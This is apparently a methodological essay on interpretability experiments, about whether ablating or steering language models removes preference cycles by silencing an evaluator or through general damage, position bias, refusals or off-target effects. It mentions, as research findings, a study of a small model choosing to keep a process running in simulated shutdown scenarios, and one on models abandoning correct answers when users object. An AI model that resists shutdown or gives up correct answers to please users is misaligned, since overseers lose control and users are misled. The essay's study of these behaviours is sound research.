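The best way to guard against mistaking general damage for consistency is to also give the model comparisons that have right answers. These should have the same two-option format, instructions and permitted replies as the preference questions, and show each pair in both orders, so that only the options differ. City populations would work well, since Chawla and colleagues already used them to study cycles.

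The pairs should range from easy to hard. A model that can no longer make fine comparisons will still rank New York above Denver in population, but it will be close to guessing when two cities are nearly the same size. Counting cycles among the cities is also useful, because if an ablation that supposedly disabled a moral evaluator also removes cycles about population, its effect is probably not specific to morality.

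Comparisons with clear-cut answers are a useful minimum test for damage. Any competent model should judge murder worse than returning a library book late. A model that fails such comparisons after an intervention is too damaged for its cycle count to mean much. Passing shows only that the model can still make coarse distinctions, so this test can't replace the hard comparisons.

Asking the same question several times measures the noise in a model's choices. If the model repeats its answers less often after the intervention, the intervention has probably added noise or turned some choices into guesses. A high repeat rate is less informative, because a model that always picks the longer option also repeats its answers every time.

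| What the intervention did | Cyclic share | Agreement on repeats | Hard factual comparisons | Clear-cut choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise to every choice | Usually rises | Falls | Get worse | Get worse |
| Left coarse levels, with guessing inside them | May fall | Falls on close pairs | Near guessing | Still right |
| Left coarse levels, with one fixed cue inside them | Falls to zero | High | Near guessing, unless the cue helps | Still right |
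| Removed one of several evaluators | May fall | Much the same | Unchanged | Still right |

Experimenters should also record probabilities, because these can change a lot without changing the number of right answers. If the log-odds in favor of the right answer fall from 4 to 1, its probability drops from 98% to 73%, but it remains the model's most likely answer. Accuracy also can't show which of two interventions did more harm if both leave the model at about the level of guessing, as the circuit ablation and the random control did with Qwen2.5-7B on abstract algebra. Questions that the unmodified model gets right 70% to 90% of the time leave room for accuracy to rise or fall.

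The experimenter should compare the damaged model with the unmodified one first, and then with random controls. Random ablations are most useful if they come from the same layers as the target ablation and do about as much general damage. For example, if the target ablation lowers a test score from 78% to 48%, the experimenter should find random ablations that also lower it to about 48% and count the cycles in the model's choices under those. If the cycles disappear there too, general damage is enough to explain the result.

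## Can a simple rule or a habit of answering by position pass for a ranking?

A model that can no longer weigh the options, perhaps because of general damage, still has to answer. It may fall back on a default rule based on one simple cue, such as length or familiarity, or give position-driven answers, which depend on an option's place or label regardless of its content. Either habit can produce choices without cycles.

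### Why one cue is enough

Any rule that gives each option a number and always picks the higher one produces a ranking, so its choices contain no cycle. The number needn't measure anything important. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) compares this kind of score to a price tag. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, no hand has a value of its own.

Suppose a model compares four acts of wrongdoing and says which is worse. Before an intervention, it picks the nurse over the landlord, the landlord over the driver, and the driver over the nurse. Afterwards, it always picks the longest description:

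| Description | Words | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A driver hits a parked car and leaves without a note. | 11 | 3 |
| A landlord keeps a tenant's deposit without giving any reason. | 10 | 2 |
| A nurse takes painkillers from a hospital ward. | 8 | 1 |
| A man murders his brother. | 5 | 0 |

The formula for wins gives 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 cycles. The choices are now perfectly consistent, and murder comes last.

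Clear-cut comparisons would expose this model, unless the researchers happened to give the worst acts the longest descriptions. A model that always picks the least risky wording would also produce a perfectly consistent ranking, with "took a life" ranked as less risky than "murdered". A model that always picks the better-known name is harder to detect, because famous cities tend to be large and it will get many population questions right. Researchers can test for this with pairs in which the less famous city is larger, such as Jacksonville, which has more residents than San Francisco.

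A length rule could itself be called an evaluator, since it ranks the options and can settle a choice alone. But the hypothesis is about the evaluators that produced the original cycles. The rule may have been one of them if length already influenced the model's choices before the intervention, but not if the model uses the rule only because the intervention left it no better way to choose.

A default rule also removes cycles only if the model follows it very consistently. If the model breaks the rule on a random fraction $f$ of pairs, there should be about $1{,}140 \times f(1-f)$ cycles among 20 options. That is 22 cycles at $f = 0.02$ and 54 at $f = 0.05$, and the second figure is almost as high as the 57 in the earlier example.

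Ordinary model judges don't follow length nearly that closely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles and four models judged the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. If the other 26% were random exceptions to a length rule, 20 options would give about 219 cycles. So a default rule can explain a near-total loss of cycles only if the intervention made the model follow that rule much more consistently than these judges followed length.

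An answer's style can also sway a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open models as judges and had another model rewrite the answers they rejected in pairwise comparisons to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then reversed about 35% of their preferences. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, only about 9% of the preferences reversed. Some rewrites may have improved the answers, but that wouldn't explain why the separate scores were so much steadier. Pairwise questions seem especially vulnerable to surface cues, and the cycle experiment uses only pairwise questions.

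### A model that always picks the first option

Take 20 options again, with 190 pairs and 1,140 triads, and a model that picks whichever option comes first. The number of cycles depends entirely on how the researchers show the pairs:

| How researchers show each pair | What the answers look like | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the order of a fixed list | A perfect ranking | 0 |
| Once, in an order drawn at random | Coin flips | About 285 |
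| In both orders, then averaged | 190 ties | 0, but no triad is testable |

If a model always picks the option shown first and each pair follows the order of a fixed list, option 1 wins all 19 of its pairs, option 2 wins 18, and so on down to option 20, which wins none. The resulting ranking is the researchers' list. If the order within each pair is random, chance determines the winner, so one triad in four is cyclic on average.

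If a model always picks the option in the same position and researchers show each pair in both orders, each option wins once and every pair is a tie. The model hasn't expressed a preference between any of the options, so a program that searches for cycles of strict preferences finds none. This result looks like perfect transitivity, even though the cyclic share is undefined (zero divided by zero).

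Careless handling of ties can produce other strange results when every pair is tied. If a program awards each tie to the option listed earlier, the list order becomes a perfect ranking. If it counts each tie as half a win, every option has 9.5 wins and the formula gives 332.5 cycles, although 20 options can form at most 330.

Even a definition of transitivity that allows for ties may not exclude a simple rule. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) defines transitivity as follows: if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, then A beats C. A model that ties every pair satisfies this definition because no option ever beats another.

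An intervention that made a model with 57 cycles always pick the first option would seem to restore transitivity under two of the three designs and make the model much less transitive under the third.

### When position takes over

Few models ignore the options completely. More often, position decides the choices that the model finds close. Let $d$ be the model's preference for A over B and $b$ its bias towards the first option, both in log-odds. The log-odds of picking A are then

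$$d + b \ \text{ with A first} \qquad\qquad d - b \ \text{ with B first}$$

The model picks the same option in both orders if its preference $d$ is larger in size than its position bias $b$, and the same position in both orders if $b$ is larger. An intervention can therefore make a model's answers depend more on position without changing its bias. For example, with $b = 1$, a model with a preference of 1.5 picks the same option in both orders, but it switches to picking the same position if the intervention halves that preference to 0.75.

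Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this dependence on closeness in seven open models that chose between investment portfolios. When one portfolio offered a higher return and a lower risk, position determined the choice in none of 1,260 pairs. Position determined the choice in 14% of pairs when the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model.

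Buchanan and Foster also tested these models and five commercial ones on trials where both options were the same portfolio. They scored each trial as

$$1 - \frac{|P_A - P_B|}{P_A + P_B}$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities of the two labels. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.2, and a model that always gives the same label scores 0.

| Model | Identical options | Transitivity |
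|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 |

Eleven of the twelve models, all but Claude 4.5 Haiku, had transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before computing these scores, so the label bias didn't produce them. But the scores can't be used to detect the bias either, because models with an extreme bias and models with little bias look almost equally transitive.

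Position matters more when the options are hard to tell apart. After Zarei and colleagues made the summaries similar in length, the judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight settings they favoured the summary next to the article, so the direction of the bias depended partly on the layout of the prompt. The researchers think the judges fall back on position when quality is hard to distinguish. The evidence is indirect, since the pairs decided by position were hardly more similar than the others.

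Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. Across 27 runs, position decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. The model picked the first text 92% of the time in one run and 11% in another. These runs are from January 2025 and used older models, but some newer models have the same problem. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order of the texts. It picked the second text in both orders in 794 of them and the first text in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 order-dependent verdicts on the same data.

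Position bias can make a judge look more rational than a less biased one. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles only in triads where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs:

| Judge, with the article shown first | Pairs decided by position | Triads left (of 800) | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 352 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 117 | 0 |

Unlike the first judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no cycles in its 117 eligible triads, but fewer than one in six of its triads were eligible. Zarei and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with a true cycle rate of about 2.5%. If an intervention turned a judge like the first into one like DeepSeek-V3.1, its cycles would disappear from the report.

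Position bias may also have caused the original cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were more often intransitive when its preferences depended more on the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% less intransitivity than using a random order, without any change to the model. Some intransitivity remained even where the order made no difference, so position wasn't the only cause. An intervention that reduces position bias could remove cycles in much the same way, without affecting an evaluator.

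### Answers that go missing

Refusals and unreadable answers remove comparisons. With 20 options, each missing comparison makes 18 triads untestable. If a model gives readable answers to a random share $r$ of the pairs, only about $r^3$ of the triads remain testable. With 80% of pairs answered, about 584 of the 1,140 triads remain, and about 29 of 57 cycles would still be detectable. With 50% answered, about 143 triads and 7 cycles remain.

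Reporting the cyclic share instead of the count works in these examples because the share stays at 5%, but the share can also fall if the missing answers are mostly to close comparisons. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 8.5% of instructions when all three candidates were similar in quality and on 4.0% when they were far apart. A model that refuses close comparisons will therefore tend to lose the triads most likely to be cyclic.

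A model that refuses every question has no cycles because it has made no choices. A model that gives the same answer every time can also have no cycles. If it always answers "A" and A always labels the first option, it behaves like the always-first model.

Changing a model can reduce the number of readable answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), an unmodified model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 91% to 95%. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer, the figure fell below 40% in most setups. RLHF is further training, but ablation or steering could have a similar effect. The utility score, which measures how likely a model is to give either answer, would reveal such a loss.

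Invalid answers can also change the apparent preference. Żatuchin describes three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries, with 500 questions in each run. It gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, and the share of valid choices that favoured the model-written text was 54%, 66% and 70%, respectively.

Letting the model abstain isn't a simple solution. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of true-or-false questions when that option was available, including many they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with a random unrelated word had a similar effect, so many of these answers probably didn't reflect real uncertainty.

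Conversely, models may avoid ties even when the options are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues had model judges compare answers that followed the instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

The extra option can affect judges that rarely choose it. When Zarei and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.1 answer "Equal", it did so in only one of 1,200 pairs, but the share of pairs on which its two answers disagreed rose from 53% to 70%. Researchers should therefore offer the same answer options before and after an intervention, or the change in format could explain the result.

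### Steering towards a letter

Steering can also push a model directly towards one label. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied steering directions for 40 sets of questions with two possible answers, usually labelled A and B. Each direction was the average difference between the model's activations for the answer that showed a certain behaviour and its activations for the other answer. The answer that showed the behaviour was A in half of the questions and B in the other half, so the effect of the letter should have cancelled out.

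Tan and colleagues balanced their training questions, but steering still worked better on some sets of questions when the desired answer was A, and on others when it was B. They call this steerability bias. It differs from ordinary position bias because a model may have no preference for A when left alone and still be easier to steer towards A than towards B.

In the cycle experiment, strong enough steering along a direction that pushes towards A will make the model answer A to everything. If A always labels whichever option in a pair comes earlier in a fixed list, those answers form a perfect ranking.

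*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering moved about a third of answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets of questions. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction can't represent well. Both studies used only Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now very old. But if steering is similarly uneven in a cycle experiment, it could reverse one of the three choices and leave the other two unchanged, which is enough to remove the cycle.

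Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested a very small model on simulated shutdown scenarios. The model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts the shutdown. Steering changed its answer from KEEP to STOP in only four cases, and in all four the unsteered model had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the other order.

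So the steering only made conflicting answers agree and never changed a preference that the model had expressed in both orders. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but an intervention that did this on a larger scale could make a model's choices look more consistent without suppressing an evaluator. Davaripour's procedure also rejected any change that took too much probability away from the two valid answers, so a failure to choose either one would not count as a changed preference.

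### Checks

Researchers should show every pair in both orders and compute a separate ranking from each. If the first round presents each pair in the order of a fixed list and the second reverses every pair, a model that always picks the first option will produce two rankings without cycles, one the reverse of the other. A model that picks the longest text will produce the same ranking twice, so this check detects a position habit but not a length rule. Researchers should report the share of pairs on which the model picks the same position both times, along with the cycle count, before and after the intervention.

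Swap tests are easy to do badly. Kirin trained a small network to predict from a model's activations which of two replies a person preferred. The network was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first, but only 19.2% of the time when it came second. An earlier check had missed the problem because it only tested whether the scores for the two orders moved in opposite directions. They did, with a correlation of −0.94, but a correlation doesn't change when a constant bias towards the first reply raises every score. Averaging over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. A team that uses such a network to find a suspected evaluator could ablate a position bias instead.

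Researchers should count ties, refusals and unreadable answers separately. The main comparison should use only triads that were testable both before and after the intervention. Researchers can also fill in the missing answers with coin flips, repeating this many times. Random answers usually add cycles, so if the number of cycles stays low, missing answers are unlikely to explain the drop.

Trials with identical options measure position and label bias directly, because the model has no other reason to choose. But bias on these trials does not necessarily mean that position decides choices between different options. Some of Buchanan and Foster's seven open models showed extreme bias on these trials, yet all seven picked the clearly better portfolio every time. If the bias score changes after an intervention, that is a reason to look at the swapped pairs, which show whether position decided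 any choices between different options.

To separate labels from positions, researchers can call the first option B and the second A, or use other symbols. They should also vary the wording and layout. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios in a compact format, Ministral 3 (8B) improved from 0.09 to 0.72 on the identical-option trials, and its transitivity score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

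The best test for a length rule is to write a short and a long version of each option with the same meaning. The model then chooses between the long version of A and the short version of B, and between the short version of A and the long version of B. A model that follows length will reverse its choice, while one that follows the content should not. Comparisons between versions of equal length show which option the model prefers when length can't decide the choice.

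Models asked to write texts of equal length often miss the target. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, only 7% to 60% of first drafts were within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. The researchers used a program to count the words and asked for revisions until the length was right. The longer summary's share of wins then fell from 74% to 57%.

Finally, researchers can test whether surface cues predict the ranking that the model shows after the intervention. The simplest way is to regress each option's number of wins on its length, familiarity and riskiness of wording. With only 20 options, five irrelevant cues will explain about 26% of the variation on average by chance, so researchers should fit the regression on one set of options and test it on another.

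A regression on individual choices can estimate position bias at the same time:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{length} + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{familiarity} + \beta_3\,\Delta\text{risk}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the first option's value minus the second's, and $\alpha$ is the bias towards the first option. Buchanan and Foster use an equation of this form, with financial return and risk in place of the surface cues. Fitting the equation before and after the intervention shows which influences grew relative to the others.

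A cue can also predict the ranking because it correlates with something that matters. Serious crimes may take more words to describe, so a model that judges seriousness well will seem to follow length. If the model keeps its ranking when the researchers swap the long and short versions, length doesn't determine its choices.

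## Could the intervention have changed something other than its target?

An intervention can remove a model's cycles by changing something the researchers didn't mean to change, even if the model keeps its general abilities and answers by content rather than position. Such an off-target effect can occur because the code alters a different quantity from the one the researchers named, or because the direction represents more than its label suggests. Even an intervention that changes the intended target may affect other behaviours, because later layers use the altered activations for many purposes.

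### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. Each resulting number is a weighted sum of all 768, so it mixes contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the projection. If it zeroes 64 numbers afterwards, it removes only part of each head's contribution.

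Take a toy layer with two heads that output $a$ and $b$, and a projection that turns these into $a + b$ and $a - b$:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | $a + b$ | $a - b$ |
| First head zeroed before the projection | $b$ | $-b$ |
| First number zeroed after the projection | 0 | $a - b$ |

Zeroing before the projection leaves no trace of $a$. Zeroing afterwards leaves $a$ in the second number and also removes some of $b$.

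Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effect. The model saw a sequence of four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with both methods and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap. Both models are tiny by current standards, but the mistake doesn't depend on size.

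A team that made this mistake could report that it had switched off "the fairness head" when it had removed a slice of every head in the layer. Checking that the model's output changed wouldn't reveal the error, because the output changes under both methods. Huang's program tests the ablation directly by confirming that the requested head's numbers are zero, that the rest of the projection's input is unchanged, and that removing the hook (the code that intercepts activations while the model runs) restores the original output exactly.

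Even if the code is correct, it doesn't show what the ablated heads do. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five (p = 0.001 for each comparison).

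But the same five heads also mattered for simple sums, where zeroing one lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.27. Zeroing the heads affected copying more than sums, and this difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not clearly so (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the evidence was even weaker (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which feed all later layers, so it isn't very surprising that they affect more than one task. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

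Huang ranks causal claims on a ladder with five rungs: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. The GPT-2 result reaches the third rung, and so would an ablation that removes cycles more effectively than ablating random heads does. Calling a component an evaluator assigns it a mechanistic role, which is a claim on the fifth rung.

### What a direction carries besides its label

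Researchers usually name a direction after the examples they used to compute it, and those examples may differ in several ways. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked for structure that different value conflicts share inside a model, and found a lot of it.

They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, asking for help to knock down a wasp nest sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores gave a margin between −100 and 100. For each pair of values, Che and Wu fitted a direction that tracks this margin. They also composed directions without using any replies from the pair in question. In the simplest version, each value $i$ gets a number $\lambda_i$ on a shared axis $a$, and the direction for value $i$ over value $j$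 is

$$w_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,a$$

Once we scale this to length 1, only the sign of $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$ matters, so every composed direction is either the shared axis or its reverse. (Che and Wu recomputed the axis for each pair from the other fifteen, so it wasn't exactly the same each time.)

They then held the amount of each direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations at a fixed positive number, and then at the negative of that number. Over eight pairs of values, the mean swing, or difference in average margin between the two settings, was 59.0 points for fitted directions, 42.8 for composed directions and 3.2 for random ones. The composed directions were nearly a single axis, pointed the right way for each conflict, but they produced almost three quarters of the effect of directions fitted to each conflict.

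In a further experiment, Che and Wu applied the direction fitted to each of ten pairs to the other nine. The swing exceeded 10 points in 86% of these 90 tests, so a direction fitted to privacy against autonomy would usually also change how the model trades harmlessness against helpfulness. The shared axis had a mean swing of 52.1 points, slightly more than the 50.4 points for the pairs' own directions, so the pair-specific labels did not improve steering on average.

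Che and Wu suggest that the axis mostly reflects a broad contrast between protective values and helpfulness or autonomy, and much less the differences among protective values such as privacy and fairness. If that's right, ablating a "privacy" direction may mainly make the model less protective in general. The steering results come from one layer of one fairly small model, with another model as the judge, so I expect the exact percentages to differ in other setups.

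Labels from other sources have similar problems. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break activations down into many separate features, each with its own direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for the closest features to 83 concepts in GPT-2 small. A handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Only seven concepts had a good match, and for one of those the feature had no causal effect. Tan and colleagues found that a direction can also push the model towards one answer letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average effect of steering fell from 4.94 standardised units to about zero when the researchers reversed the coding of the answers.

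### Why one random direction is too few

Che and Wu used only one random direction for each pair of values, and they report that some of these caused large changes. The mean swing was only 3.2 points, but swings in opposite directions cancel in the mean. For example, four random directions with swings of +30, −25, +12 and −4 would average 3.25 points.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate events in stories, used a single random direction as a control. That direction moved the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at twice that strength. The researchers' own direction had a much larger effect, but they still describe one random direction as a limited control that doesn't show what arbitrary directions do.

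Suppose a target direction is no more special than a random one. It will still remove more cycles than a single random direction about half the time. The probability that it beats all of $B$ random directions is

$$\frac{1}{B+1}$$

If the target direction were no different from a random one, its chance of removing more cycles than every random direction tested would be 5% with 19 random directions and 1% with 99. With 20 options, asking about every pair in both orders under 99 random directions takes 37,620 questions with one-letter answers, which is feasible for an open model. If the team chose the target because it removed the most cycles out of many candidates, the team has to apply the same selection to the random directions.

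A random direction of the same length as the target (a "norm-matched" direction) can still disturb the model less, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scaled each direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The target direction makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. None of the 320 random directions had as large an effect as the target, but their average effect was 26.5% of the target's.

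A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so effects that depend on which way it points should roughly cancel in this average. The remaining quarter probably comes from the disruption itself. Disruption won't always have this effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), random directions matched for disruption had almost no average effect.

Testing more random directions still reveals little about directions that partly resemble the target, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to right angles to it. Luo and colleagues also tested directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the target (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles). These had 73% of the target's effect on average. A "fairness" direction could therefore have a larger effect than every random direction even if that effect comes from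 something it shares with caution or politeness.

### How a change spreads

Even a direction with an accurate label can affect other behaviours, because later layers may use what it changes for several purposes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include empathy, asking for clarification and sensitivity to risk in borderline requests.

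For each behaviour, they used the difference in average activation between two opposite sets of prompts as a direction, and kept it only if steering along it changed the intended behaviour. That left 52, 52 and 47 directions for the three models. They then steered along each direction at five strengths within the range where the text remained fluent. Each model wrote four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength, and a separate model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

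For each prompt $p$, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ at different strengths of steering towards behaviour $i$. The average slope is one entry in a cross-effect matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \text{slope}_{ijp}$$

A row of the matrix lists everything that one direction changes. Filling in the matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

After correction for the number of tests, between 33% and 50% of the entries showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, which is modest on a four-point scale, but the largest exceeded one point. In a small check, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The number of side effects varied a lot between directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards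 initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Directions that made replies more elaborate tended to increase initiative, examples and explanation together, while directions that made replies terse tended to reduce all three. This suggests that many directions with different names have partly the same effect, though it isn't clear how much of this carries over to an experiment where the model answers with a single letter.

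Steering along a "fairness" direction may change how a model treats risk even if that direction is at right angles to the "risk" direction. The common precaution of checking that the cosine between two directions is small may therefore not be enough. If side effects came only from overlap between directions, the effect of steering towards A on B should have the same sign as the effect of steering towards B on A. The signs were opposite in 18% to 26% of pairs where both effects were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

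Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without any steering. They used ordinary text to learn a map $W$ from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a direction $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ there. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is

$$\widehat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

For the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, this method was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. On this particular test, the plain cosine did nearly as well as the method, at 66% to 75%. Forecasts like these can help a team decide which behaviours to test first, but they're wrong too often to replace the tests.

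### A fairness direction that lowers sensitivity to risk

Suppose a model compares three plans for spending flood relief money, and three criteria affect its choices:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| People helped | C | A | B |

These are the rankings from Condorcet's example. With weights of 0.40 for fairness, 0.35 for safety and 0.25 for people helped, a weighted vote on each pair of plans produces a cycle.

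A team steers against a direction labelled "fairness", hoping to reduce the weight on fairness to zero. That weight falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. Because the direction also carries sensitivity to risk, the weight on safety falls from 0.35 to 0.05.

| | Fairness | Safety | People helped | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Cycle |
| What the team intended | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | B, then C, then A |
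| What happened | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | A, then B, then C |
| The change in fairness alone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Cycle |
| The change in safety alone | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | A, then B, then C |

The cycle disappears, and the team reports that it has silenced the fairness evaluator. But the loss of sensitivity to risk would have removed the cycle even if fairness had not changed, and the small change in fairness would not have been enough by itself. Fairness now has more than half of the remaining weight, so the model follows the fairness ranking exactly.

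Testing random directions would probably not expose this mistake. Few of them would lower the weight on safety, so most would leave the cycle in place and the "fairness" direction would look special. The team needs to test each criterion separately. It could offer the model some plans that differ only in the chance of a dam failing and others that differ only in fairness. If the intervention makes the model much less careful about dams but hardly changes its choices about fairness, the "fairness" label is wrong.

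The team can then steer the model the opposite way along a separate risk direction until its answers about dams return to normal. If the cycle comes back while the answers about fairness stay where they were, the change in sensitivity to risk explains why the cycle disappeared. This test works only if the second direction doesn't have too many side effects of its own.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, deliberately produced a similar off-target effect in a real model. Zhou computed a "fear" direction from photographs of emotional scenes, after filtering out pictures of damaged buildings, and added it while Qwen2.5-VL-7B assessed buildings after earthquakes. The model then flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings (75.7%), up from 10 (27.0%). It had become more likely to call a building unsafe, but no better at telling unsafe buildings from others. Zhou's sensitivity scores imply that it also wrongly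 flagged 10 of the other 28 buildings, up from none. Random directions of the same length and a "happiness" direction had no significant effect.

### What each control can exclude

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many random directions, matched in length or disruption | Any push of this size removes the cycles | The direction carries something besides its label |
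| Random components from the same layers | Any ablation of this size at this depth removes them | The component serves several behaviours |
| A direction for an unrelated value | Any meaningful direction removes them | Side effects that only the target direction has |
| A direction that failed validation | The procedure removes them whatever direction it uses | The direction carries something besides its label |
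| Hooks installed but inactive | The software removes them | Everything that the intervention itself does |

Huang's layer-matched control avoids the main weakness of Feldhus and colleagues' size-matched ablations, which could fall in any layer. But the random components also have to be active on the questions, since removing an inactive component changes nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, drew their random features from those active on the same question. In one control they also matched how much the ablation changed the activation. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, reject any individual case where random ablations also move the output by more than a fixed amount.

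A wrong-target control, which is a direction for an unrelated value, is hard to choose. Zhou's happiness direction worked well because it came from the same photographs by the same method and didn't change the building assessments. Che and Wu's results suggest that two directions for human values will often overlap in their effects. If an "honesty" direction removes the cycles as well as the "fairness" direction does, the effect isn't specific to fairness. If the honesty direction doesn't remove the cycles, the team still has to show that it changes honesty, because a direction that does nothing would give the same result. In the flood relief example, a risk direction would be the most revealing choice, so testing several values is better than picking the one that seems least related.

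In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how models abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and fitted a direction for this behaviour in eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction predicted the behaviour well on new questions, and ablating it lowered the rate of abandoned answers from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction predicted the behaviour too poorly to pass validation, and ablating it in the same way changed the rate by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −5.9 to +2.1).

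They conclude that the procedure has no generic effect on behaviour. That seems too strong to me, because the interval includes −4.8 points, which is the size of the effect in the larger model. The control also comes from a different model, which may respond differently to any ablation. A failed direction from the same model would be a better control, for instance one fitted after shuffling the labels on the examples. The researchers should then check how close it is to the real direction. When Luo and colleagues shuffled labels this way, a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

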